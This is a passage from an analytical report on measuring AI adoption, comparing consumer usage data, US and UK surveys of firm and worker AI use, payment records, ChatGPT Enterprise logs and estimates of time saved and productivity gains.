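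More recent users follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) examined a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than in their first four weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The message figure is more informative because the task count is cumulative, so a user who tries the image tool once, to make a birthday card, raises the count permanently. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated people who stopped using ChatGPT, and leaving them out would raise the measured growth in messages.

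In October 2024, Altman wrote that the volume of tokens across OpenAI's systems had grown 50-fold in under a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown about two and a half to three times, so Epoch AI calculated that tokens per user might have risen by as much as 20 times. But OpenAI's systems also serve other companies' software, and a firm that runs a million documents through a model adds many tokens without anyone chatting more. Models had also begun to give longer answers, so the same question could produce more tokens without any deeper use. Reasoning models have since become more widespread, which makes token counts an even poorer guide to what people do.

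Time spent and frequency of use have changed much less. Epoch AI's December 2025 report put average time in the ChatGPT app at 17 minutes a day, only 6% more than in March. Gemini's users more than doubled their time, to about 11 minutes. In three rounds of polling between June and November 2025, the share of American voters who used AI at least once or twice a week went from 36.5% to 38.9%, which Epoch AI calls essentially flat. However, a poll with that threshold can't detect heavier use among people who already meet it, such as someone who goes from two questions a week to fifty.

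The older polls conflict on whether people are using AI more often. Epoch AI cites Pew Research Center surveys in which Americans reported interacting with AI about as often in 2024 as in 2022. This is surprising because ChatGPT came out only a month before 2022 ended, though respondents may have been thinking of other kinds of AI. Gallup found that the share of employees using AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025.

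The evidence supports Evans's view that typical use was light in 2025, but not the idea that it would stay light. Evans doubted that better models would help people who can't think of anything to ask. That may be right for many users, but use began growing again among the earliest users, which shows that people can find new uses years after they join.

### When light use is valuable

Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. A tenant who asks once whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and gets the money back, has had more from one conversation than someone else gets from a month of rewording emails. People see a doctor or a lawyer only a few times a year, and nobody would call those visits trivial. (The same reasoning applies to mistakes, since one wrong answer about a medicine can outweigh hundreds of good ones about recipes.)

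OpenAI's overhang report describes how Mark Jeffrey, a Belgian IT professional with cancer, used ChatGPT to interpret lab results, translate medical reports between three languages and work out reimbursement rules. He then pursued an additional treatment that Belgium did not reimburse, getting the prescription in Belgium and the medicine in Germany. OpenAI picked the story to promote its product, and one patient's account can't establish a medical benefit. But the account does show what he used ChatGPT for and what he did next, which a count of messages leaves out.

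Time spent is an even worse measure of how much people depend on agents. Newton's insurance form would have taken longer to complete by hand. The more of the job Dots does alone, the fewer messages and minutes appear in the records. If agents spread, people could depend on AI much more while spending less time in the app.

Using AI outside work also has value, but little of it appears in gross domestic product (GDP), which mainly counts goods and services that people pay for. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, who used choice experiments to measure how much people would be willing to pay for generative AI, which most people used free. They put the surplus in the United States in 2024 at $97 billion or more, about a third of one per cent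 of the country's GDP that year.

Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI affects activity outside paid work about as much as it affects paid work, and possibly more. The message counts support this only weakly, because one message that fixes a company's software may be worth more than many messages about dinner. But the suggestion is reasonable for uses that replace unpaid work at home, such as planning meals or helping children with homework.

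This value doesn't count towards deep economic integration and can lower measured output. If parents use a free assistant to teach their daughter algebra and stop paying a tutor, the family may be better off, but the tutor's fee disappears from GDP.

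## How many firms and workers use AI on the job

Estimates of how many firms and workers use AI come mainly from surveys, because chat records contain little information about employers. The survey results for the United States vary widely. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024. Allen's figures of 18%, 41% and 78% for late 2025 come from three surveys with different questions and respondents.

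| Survey | Who answers | What counts as a yes | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, Census Bureau | Whoever replies for the business | AI use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, by academic and Federal Reserve economists | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 41% of workers |
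| Survey of Business Uncertainty, Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Senior executives | Use of any of seven kinds of AI technology | 78%, weighted by employment |

### Ten firms, three rates

Imagine an economy with ten firms and 1,000 workers.

| Firm | Workers | Does the firm say it uses AI? | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank | 600 | Yes | 300 |
| A manufacturer | 180 | Yes | 60 |
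| Eight small firms together | 220 | No | 50 |

Two of the ten firms say they use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 20%. Those two employ 780 of the 1,000 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 78%. In total, 410 workers (41%) use AI themselves. Real firms are even more unequal in size. According to Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees and together employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56%.

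The wording of the question can also change the result. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". If the manufacturer used AI only to write advertisements, it would have answered no, and the firm-weighted rate would have been 10%.

### Why weighting is only part of the explanation

Allen thinks the biggest cause of the disagreement is probably that the surveys count different units and sample different mixes of firms. But weighting by employment closes only a small part of the widest gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Census answers this way, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Weighting changes the executive survey even less, from 69% when every firm in its sample counts equally to 78%.

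About 27% of firms in the executive survey have at least 250 employees, compared with 2% in the Census sample, but this difference can't account for the rest of the gap. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) charted the Census data by firm size and found that only about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in early 2026. A Census sample made up entirely of such firms would still have given about 30%. Most of the remaining gap must come from differences in the questions and the people who answer them.

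The executives respond to a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for processing data. The list reminds them of uses they might otherwise forget, and a factory with robots but no chatbot can count as an adopter. Allen reports that the employment-weighted rate falls from 78% to 54% when only large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are counted. The 54% is more comparable to the 41% of workers who use generative AI. The 13-point gap is easy to explain because not everyone at a firm with AI uses it.

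The Census question gives a few examples of AI but no checklist. The bureau first designed it to detect significant use, and Allen suggests that firms may still understand it that way and answer no when only a few people use a chatbot. Large companies may also underreport their AI use. According to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, the bureau selects businesses by tax number and asks them to reply only for the business named in each letter. A subsidiary could therefore truthfully answer no while the head office uses AI every day.

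Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are best placed to know what their firms use. But Allen points out that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Soon after ChatGPT came out, they may instead have felt pressure to play down AI use, because companies were worried about security. Surveys that lean towards big organisations can give even higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

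About 10% of businesses tell the Census Bureau that they don't know whether they use AI. The bureau keeps them in the total, but leaving them out would raise the 18% only to about 20%. Businesses that don't reply create more uncertainty. The survey is voluntary, and in late 2025 about 20,000 of the roughly 200,000 businesses contacted in each round answered. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that the bureau corrects for differences in response by state, sector and firm size. The bureau can't correct for AI users being more or less willing to reply than similar firms that don't use AI.

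### Use that employers don't report

Workers may also use AI without their employers' knowledge or approval. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found substantial use of this kind, but Allen doubts that it still explains much of the disagreement, because executives now report such high adoption.

The Census figures suggest it may matter more than that. An employment-weighted rate should be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI, but the Census rate is 32%, while 41% of workers report using AI. If both figures were accurate and covered the same people, at least 9% of workers would be using AI at firms that reported none. The eight small firms in the example have 50 such workers.

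Some of the nine points may come from differences in coverage, since the Census survey leaves out public administration and businesses without employees. Managers may also leave out AI use they know about, such as an employee drafting emails with ChatGPT, because they don't consider it use by the business. That could explain why *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* counted more firms where workers use AI in their tasks than firms that use it in a business function.

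### How much use is enough for a yes

Surveys of workers disagree mostly about occasional users. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of nearly 24,000 employed adults in early 2026, in which 50% used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in a March household survey had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks. That survey also counted older kinds of AI, such as voice recognition. The Real-Time Population Survey, which covers only generative AI, put the share at 45% in May.

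| Survey | Any use | Past week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Gallup, first quarter of 2026 | 50% | 28% a few times a week or more | 13% |
| Census household survey, March 2026 | 55% | about 39% | about 13% |

The last two figures for the household survey are calculated from Census Bureau data on the 55% of workers who had ever used AI at work. Of that group, 24% used it every day in the previous week and 30% did not use it at all, so 70% used it at least once. Multiplying the 24% and the 70% by 55% gives 13% of all workers for daily use and 39% for weekly use.

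The surveys give nearly the same results when they cover the same period. The St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that 39% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used AI weekly by the second quarter of 2026, the same share as in the household survey. The best-supported estimate for early 2026 is that about one in eight American workers used AI every day and somewhat under two in five used it in a given week.

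The surveys also largely agree on which industries use AI most. Allen gives these figures for late 2025:

| Industry | Firms using AI (Census) | Workers using generative AI (Real-Time Population Survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

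Industries rank in almost the same order in both columns, although the worker rate in wholesale trade is nearly four times the firm rate. It is therefore much safer to say that finance uses AI more than restaurants do than to give an exact rate for either.

### Two breaks in the Census series

The Census survey is the best source for the share of firms that use AI. Each year the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses, divides them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks. Each business receives the survey every 12 weeks, so two consecutive results come from different businesses. Small changes from one result to the next mean little, so Allen and Willison both average several surveys.

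*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the rate under the original question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. A government shutdown then stopped the survey for six weeks. When the survey resumed on 17 November 2025, the bureau asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. The old rate took a year to rise by four points, so nearly all of this jump must come from the new wording.

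No single conversion factor can join the two series. Allen found that when the question changed, the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. A likely reason is that law firms that use AI mostly use it to produce legal work, which the old question already covered. A manufacturer can use AI only in its accounts or marketing, which the old question did not cover.

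The second break came on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and added a note that the term used to be AI. Willison points out that the examples also changed, from technical terms such as machine learning to uses such as data analysis, coding, customer service and quality control. The strange name might lead some firms to say no, and the more concrete examples might lead others to say yes.

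So far the net effect looks small. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's results, lists a rate of 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October, the last result under the old name. The next two were 24.2% and 25.0%. With about 20,000 replies per survey, chance alone could produce the initial dip. But the rate had been rising by about half a percentage point per survey since July, and both new results are a little below that trend. The wording may have had a small effect, but two results aren't enough to tell.

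Comparisons within each wording remain valid, so the rises from 3.7% to about 10% and from 17.3% to 24.6% both show real growth. The nearly sevenfold increase from 3.7% to 25% overstates growth, because much of it comes from the broader question. For now, it is safest to treat the "Super Intelligence" results as a third series. The speed of growth before and after November 2025 can't be reliably compared either, because it increased in percentage points but fell in relative terms. The old rate rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in its last full year, and the new one rose by 7.3 points, or 42%, in its first 11 months.

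(Dates can also mislead. Grundy and Breaux date their 19.8% to 3 May 2026, when collection ended, while Kent Applied lists the same result under 19 April, the end of the two weeks that the question covered.)

Comparisons between groups of firms in the same survey are also valid. In Willison's six-survey averages to early October 2026, 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 249, between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50, and about 23% of all firms. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Under the broader question, the rate for large companies has since risen by about ten points in eight months.

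Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate between mid-May and late July was 21% to 22%. Allen found a similar match in the first half of 2025. Neither period included a sudden jump in adoption that firms hadn't expected, though this doesn't rule one out.

### A rise and an unexplained fall among workers

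The share of workers using generative AI on the job has mostly risen since 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, used the same question throughout and puts the share at 33% in August 2024, 31% in late 2024 and 45% in May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow, because in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI.

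The rate fell to 40.5% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Brown (2026) notes the fall in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* but has found no explanation for it. Each round surveys about 3,500 workers, so by a rough calculation, chance would usually move the rate by no more than two or three points between rounds. Summer holidays are a weak explanation because the rate rose in August 2025.

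Some workers may have stopped using AI, or the sample may have differed in a way that weighting didn't correct. The Census rate for firms kept rising over the same months, which makes a large fall in use at work less likely. Until another round comes out, 40% to 45% is a better summary of the current level than either figure alone.

### Firms that pay for AI

Payment records avoid the errors that faulty memory and vague questions cause in surveys. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. Benaich gives Ramp's adoption figure for September 2026 as 55.9%, more than twice the Census rate.

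Ramp's data record actual payments, but its customers are not a representative sample of American firms. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* for spring 2026 nevertheless presents its March adoption rate of 50.4% as the share of "U.S. businesses" and sets it beside a government estimate of 18.9%. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* finds much lower rates in another set of payment records, although it counts any firm that has ever paid for AI as an adopter, a looser test than Ramp's. Only 10% of its newest group of small firms, from 2025, had adopted AI within six months.

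Payment data also miss some AI use and overstate other use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. A firm that pays for subscriptions nobody uses still counts as an adopter.

The index barely moved between July, when it stood at 56% according to TechInformed, and September, when it stood at 55.9%. Part of the earlier rise, from 50.4% in March, may come from a change Ramp made in June to how it tracks AI vendors, which it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Spending was still growing in the autumn, rising by 1.65% in October to a new peak, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

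A firm can count as an adopter in this index while spending very little on AI. TechInformed reports that the median adopter spent $12 per employee a month, compared with a median of $7,401 among the top 1%.

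## How much of a firm's work AI has entered

A firm that writes one advertisement a month with ChatGPT and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI both count as adopters. The Census Bureau's questions about business functions help tell them apart. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is based on the answers of about 117,000 businesses, collected between November 2025 and early 2026.

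Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Most adopting firms, then, use AI more often to promote and plan the business than to make or deliver what they sell. This distinction is less clear for a law firm or a software company, where writing is a large part of production.

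A firm that uses AI in only a few functions may still be using it in a large share of them. Most American firms are small, and a plumbing company with four employees may have only five or six separate functions, so using AI in three of them is a lot. A count of functions also treats light and heavy use alike, because a firm can report AI in marketing whether it uses AI to draft an occasional post or to run every campaign.

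Use by individual workers is narrow too. Among firms whose workers used generative AI in their tasks, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analyzing documents. About 65% of firms reported three or fewer such tasks.

The bureau also asked whether AI helped with existing tasks, replaced them or created new ones. Among firms using AI, 66% said it only helped with existing tasks. Another 25% said it helped and also replaced tasks, created new ones or both. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Employment fell for AI-related reasons at 2% of firms.

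That 2% is a share of firms, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs lost. A bank that cuts 3,000 jobs counts the same as a bakery that cuts one. The great majority of firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the figure mostly describes businesses that had few jobs to cut.

### Which kinds of AI use go with job cuts

The Census researchers then used regression analysis, which compares firms that differ in one respect while holding other measured differences constant. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employment decreases were more likely at firms that used AI across more functions and at firms that had invested more in their operations to use it. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link with employment decreases once the researchers accounted for functions and investment.

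Two insurers might invest equally in AI and use it in six functions each, but employees at one use it for two kinds of task and employees at the other for eight. The regression gives no reason to expect more job cuts at the second insurer. If employees at both used AI for the same number of tasks but one insurer used it in more functions, that insurer would be more likely to have cut jobs.

This is what one would expect if using AI and integrating it into a firm's processes have different effects. If forty clerks at an insurer each save half an hour a day on letters, they free up twenty hours a day in total, but the insurer can't cut a fraction of each clerk's job. It can plan for a smaller office once a system checks cover and fills in files before any clerk sees them.

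The regression doesn't prove that integration causes job cuts. An insurer under pressure to save money might adopt AI across the company and also cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Because few firms reported decreases in staff, the researchers could have missed a small effect of workers' own use of AI. The same analysis links all three (functions, tasks and investment) to better commercial performance, but successful firms also have more money to spend on AI.

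### AI in the main tasks of a job

The best evidence on individual tasks comes from the Real-Time Population Survey. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher used answers from 13,920 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 for the St. Louis Fed's task study. The researchers couldn't ask each person about thousands of possible tasks, so they first asked for the respondent's occupation. They then used O*NET, a government-sponsored database that lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, such as "prepare research reports", and rates their importance in each occupation.

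Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation and ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the activities it regularly helped with. If 100 respondents prepare research reports and 60 use AI to do so, the adoption rate for that task is 60%.

Based on these rates, the researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The table groups occupations and tasks by the share of workers who use AI in them, giving more weight to occupations with more workers and to tasks that more people perform.

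| Share of workers using AI | Occupations in this range | Tasks in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 19% | 57% |
| 20% to 50% | 41% | 40% |
| 50% to 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Over 70% | 16% | None |

In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have more than half of workers using it. The highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. No respondent reported using AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or present menus to customers.

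An occupation can have a high AI adoption rate even when each of its tasks has a low one. Suppose ten market analysts each perform the same five tasks. Eight of them use AI for two tasks each, and the two tasks vary from analyst to analyst. The occupation's adoption rate is 80%, while the average rate for its tasks is 32%.

Taking the middle of each ten-point band in the published distribution gives a rough average task rate of 20% for the whole workforce, which means AI regularly helps with about one in five of the main tasks people perform. A little over 40% of workers used AI at work in these months, so if users and non-users perform similar numbers of main tasks, a typical user gets help with nearly half of theirs. Adoption is therefore shallow largely because many people doing the same work don't use AI at all.

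The researchers found that differences between tasks explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for a given task. Adding differences between individual workers raised that to 44%, while age, sex, race and education contributed very little. Some people apparently use AI for much of their work while colleagues in similar jobs don't use it.

But the survey can't separate workers' own choices to use AI from their employers' decisions. If 35% of people who perform a task use AI for it, about a third of the staff at every company may have chosen to, or about a third of companies may have built AI into the task for everyone. Only the second would be process integration. Since no task has more than 70% of its workers using AI, nearly all employers can't have built AI into the same task, but some firms may have done so fully while others haven't started.

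### Clerical jobs with surprisingly little use

Researchers have tried to predict where AI will matter by giving occupations exposure scores. One widely used score counts the tasks in an occupation for which a language model is judged able to at least double a worker's productivity. The St. Louis Fed study fitted a line between such scores and actual adoption and looked for occupations far from the line. The "expected" rate below is the adoption rate the line predicts from an occupation's score.

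| Occupation | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |

Medical secretaries write letters, arrange appointments and keep records, all of which a language model can help with, yet only about one in six uses AI. The researchers suspect that confidentiality rules, standard procedures and limited technical skills hold back use. Teachers and repair workers have more freedom to decide how they work, which may explain why they use AI more than expected from their scores.

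The gap for clerical work is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Respondents can report only the AI they notice, and a medical secretary may not think of an automatic suggestion in the records software as generative AI. The researchers therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. The survey also misses work that AI has taken over from people. When a voice assistant answers a call that used to go to a receptionist, no receptionist reports using AI for it. Both problems are most likely in clerical jobs, because employers there usually choose the software and the procedure.

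Some of the individual rates are also imprecise. The study includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, chance alone could move a rate by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The finding that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI therefore deserves little weight. The low rates for clerical work are more credible because they appear across several related jobs.

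### Signs that users find more uses

Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, or about 9% of the average number of tasks people perform. The researchers think this comes partly from learning. Someone who has learned to check AI summaries of one kind of document can apply the same habits to another. The difference may also arise because enthusiasts start early and would use AI for more tasks anyway.

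A second test partly answers it. For each worker and task, the researchers looked at how often other people used AI for the worker's other tasks. Someone whose other duties include data analysis, where AI use is common, has had more reason to learn to use AI than someone whose other duties are mostly manual. When workers' other duties led them to use AI for an additional 10% of those tasks, they were roughly five or six percentage points more likely to use it for the task in question. This holds among workers in the same broad occupational group. The result could still mislead if, even within a group, people who are keener on AI gravitate to jobs with more duties where its use is common, but the two tests together make it likely that some learning takes place.

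Among people who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, while the share of workers using AI at work rose from 31% to 45%. Total hours must therefore have grown by nearly half. Experienced workers may still be using AI more, with the average held down by newcomers who start with only an hour or two. Better tools can also do more in the same time.

### Records from ChatGPT Enterprise

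OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Enterprise provides the strongest evidence that firms deepen their use of AI after adopting it. Firms that were already customers in June 2025 were getting nearly four times as much text from the product by March 2026, while the total for all customers rose sevenfold.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that growth accelerated in early 2026 among both new and old customers. If the cause were gradual learning inside each firm, firms would have sped up at different times, depending on when they started, so something probably changed for all of them at once. Better models are one possible cause. Coding agents are not the main explanation, because OpenAI's own agent, Codex, generated little of the text in this period. Longer answers may also account for some of the increase.

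For a closer look, Chatterji and colleagues matched users to job titles at 1,764 organisations and examined their activity six months after adoption. Use was not confined to technical staff. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of weekly users, executives, founders and partners 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. (These are shares of users, so they don't show what proportion of each firm's engineers or accountants used ChatGPT. Many users also had no usable job title.)

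Trainees and other early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. A firm's high message count may therefore come mainly from people with little power to change how it operates. One message from a director about reorganising a department could change its processes more than fifty from a trainee about spreadsheets.

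The researchers also sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task. In a given week, more than half of users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. The pattern was similar in every major industry. Finance workers asked about financial and tax matters more often than other workers did, but writing, technical work and drafting messages accounted for much of the volume.

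The similarity of messages across industries suggests that firms use ChatGPT for general office help. If banks and retailers had each rebuilt their own processes around it, their messages should differ more. But some of the similarity may come from automated classification. The St. Louis Fed researchers found that more than 15% of conversations in OpenAI's earlier consumer data fell under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. A lawyer revising a contract and a hospital manager revising a safety procedure are both editing text, and a classifier without information about their jobs can't distinguish them. The Enterprise study uses other categories, but broad ones like "documentation" could have the same effect.

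### What the Enterprise records leave out

The customers differ greatly from typical firms. Among American public companies, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Chatterji and colleagues found that adopters had also accumulated more spending per employee on administration, research and software before ChatGPT existed, which may have prepared them to use it. Growth at such companies is therefore a poor guide to what small builders or restaurants will do.

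Larger companies were more likely to buy the product, but those that adopted it had fewer messages and fewer weekly users relative to their workforce. Employment-weighted adoption rates can therefore especially overstate the depth of AI use, because they give the most weight to the companies with the least use per employee.

The records also exclude use of OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model without anyone opening ChatGPT. The study therefore leaves out one of the main channels for process integration. For example, an insurer that wanted AI to read every incoming claim would normally connect its claims system through an API rather than have clerks paste each claim into a chat window.

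It also doesn't measure whether any process changed, such as whether a firm dropped a step, moved a decision to another department or began to serve customers faster. The researchers, who all work for OpenAI or did the study under contract to it, are cautious about what the growth means. They describe firms as still learning how to integrate AI, and argue that its long-run value depends on whether scattered individual use develops into something the whole organisation can do.

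### British firms and their staff

The British government has asked businesses the same questions about AI two years running. For the second survey, interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results in October as *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share of businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and reached 45% in real estate.

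Interviewers spoke to 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 for the first round of *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the science and technology ministry, DSIT. Technopolis, one of the two research firms that ran the survey, reported that an average of 30% of staff used AI at firms that had adopted it. Text tools were the most common technology, used by 85% of adopters, and AI agents were the least common.

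Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), which summarizes the first round, reports that 53% of adopters used AI constantly, but this describes firms rather than individual workers. A firm could give that answer because one marketing assistant has a chatbot open all day, even if nobody else there uses AI. The figure is therefore compatible with only 30% of staff using AI, and it isn't comparable with the one in eight American workers who use AI daily.

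The same summary reports that 57% of adopters had developed new or improved processes. This figure comes closer to measuring process integration than any count of users, but managers can reasonably include quite small changes in it. A shared template for AI-written emails would count as an improved process, even though going back to the old process would hardly affect the firm.

These averages may not apply to 2026. The share of firms using AI doubled between the rounds, so at least half of the 2026 adopters were probably new. If new adopters start by giving AI to a few employees, the average share of staff using it could fall even while that share rises at every firm that was already using AI.

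The Office for National Statistics reports that AI use among British businesses with ten or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 over that time, and just 10% of adopters used AI extensively across their operations. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) concludes that most use it only superficially.

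The average fairly describes how many AI technologies these firms use, but its small rise, from 1.4 to 1.6, is little evidence of whether individual firms are using more of them. Out of every 100 businesses, 12 used AI at the start and 35 at the end. If the 23 new adopters used 1.4 technologies each, as the first adopters had, then the original 12 must have reached about 2.0 to bring the overall average to 1.6. Their increase would be three times the rise in the average.

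The number of technologies a firm uses is also a weak measure of depth. An insurer could replace separate translation and transcription tools with one general assistant, which would lower its count. It could also move the same language model from drafting letters to assessing claims, and its count would not reflect this large change in the process.

### More messages and changed processes

Firms' use of AI is shallow but probably deepening. Average weekly hours and technologies per firm stayed flat, but beginners kept joining the groups being averaged, which could hide growth among earlier users. Records that follow the same customers over time show rapid growth, although they come from one vendor and cover unusually large firms. The learning effects in the task survey also suggest that use is deepening, but much more slowly.

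The evidence that AI is becoming more integrated into firms' processes is weaker because few researchers have measured this more than once. The Census Bureau's detailed questions about functions and investment are a good starting point, but a single round of answers can't show a trend. The task survey has four rounds, but the researchers mainly pool them to get enough answers for each task. A rise in messages doesn't show deeper integration either, since employees can send four times as many messages without their employer changing any procedures.

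Workers may send fewer messages to AI as integration deepens, as they may when agents take over whole tasks. Clerks in the imaginary claims office might send 2,000 messages a week when they use AI to draft letters. Once the claims system sends routine letters without a prompt, they might send only 200, about difficult cases.

If the next Census supplement showed that each firm uses AI in more functions, especially production and distribution, where it is still rare, that would be better evidence of integration. So would finding a few tasks in which nearly everyone uses AI because the employer's process requires it. Medical secretaries would be a good group to watch. They use AI little now, and much of their use probably depends on what hospitals and clinics build into their records systems. A sudden rise would therefore suggest that employers had changed the process, not merely that more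 secretaries had become curious.

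## From hours saved to output, pay and growth

AI can raise output even at a firm that has not changed its processes, because an employee who finishes one task sooner can start another. Economists estimate the possible gain using surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

### The arithmetic of saved time

Time savings across a workforce are the product of three fractions:

time savings = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours in which they use it × time saved per hour of use

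The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives American figures for the second quarter of 2026, from the Real-Time Population Survey. In a given week, 39.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Of all work hours, 6.3% involved AI and 2.2% were saved, which is about 21 minutes saved for each hour of use. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spent 16% of their work time using AI, so a user with a 40-hour week would use it for a little over six hours and save a little over two.

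Multiplying the time savings by pass-through gives the extra output.

The survey asks people who used AI for work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The researchers divide those extra hours by the hours the person worked, and count non-users as saving nothing. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, savings rose from 1.62% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.16% in early 2026. So in early 2026, 100 hours of work accomplished what would have taken 102.16 hours without AI. If workers turned all their saved time into output, output per hour was about 2.2% higher than without AI.

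That 2.2% is how much higher output is than it would be without AI, and AI adds to growth only when this gap widens. A year earlier, workers could already do in 100 hours what would have taken 101.62 without AI, so AI added about half a percentage point to growth over the year. If savings stayed at 2.16%, output would remain 2.2% higher, but AI would stop adding to growth.

| | Full pass-through | Half pass-through |
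|---|---|---|
| Gain in output per hour by early 2026, compared with no AI | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Added to growth over the previous year | 0.54 points | 0.27 points |
| Share of 2.2% productivity growth | About a quarter | About an eighth |

The 2.2% in the last row is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 estimate of average yearly growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming over the current business cycle. That average covers a longer period than the time savings do, and the comparison also depends on the quarters chosen. Time savings rose only 0.36 percentage points, from 1.81% in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17% a year later. Even if all of that increase had turned into extra output, it would explain only about a sixth of a year's growth at the 2.2% rate.

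Most of the increase in savings seems to have come from new users. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reported that the average user saved 5.4% of their hours in November 2024. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 was about 5.5% (2.17% divided by the 39.2% of workers who used AI). This small change is surprising given how much AI models improved in between. As with average hours of use, new users may be lowering the average and obscuring larger gains among experienced users.

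All these figures depend on people's guesses about how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. People also do some work only because AI makes it easy, so the figures can overstate savings. A consultant who has AI draft five versions of a slide might honestly report saving three hours, but would otherwise have made one version in forty minutes. The figures can also understate savings because the top answer is "more than four hours", so a person who saves ten hours may look the same as one who saves five. Improvements in quality aren't counted.

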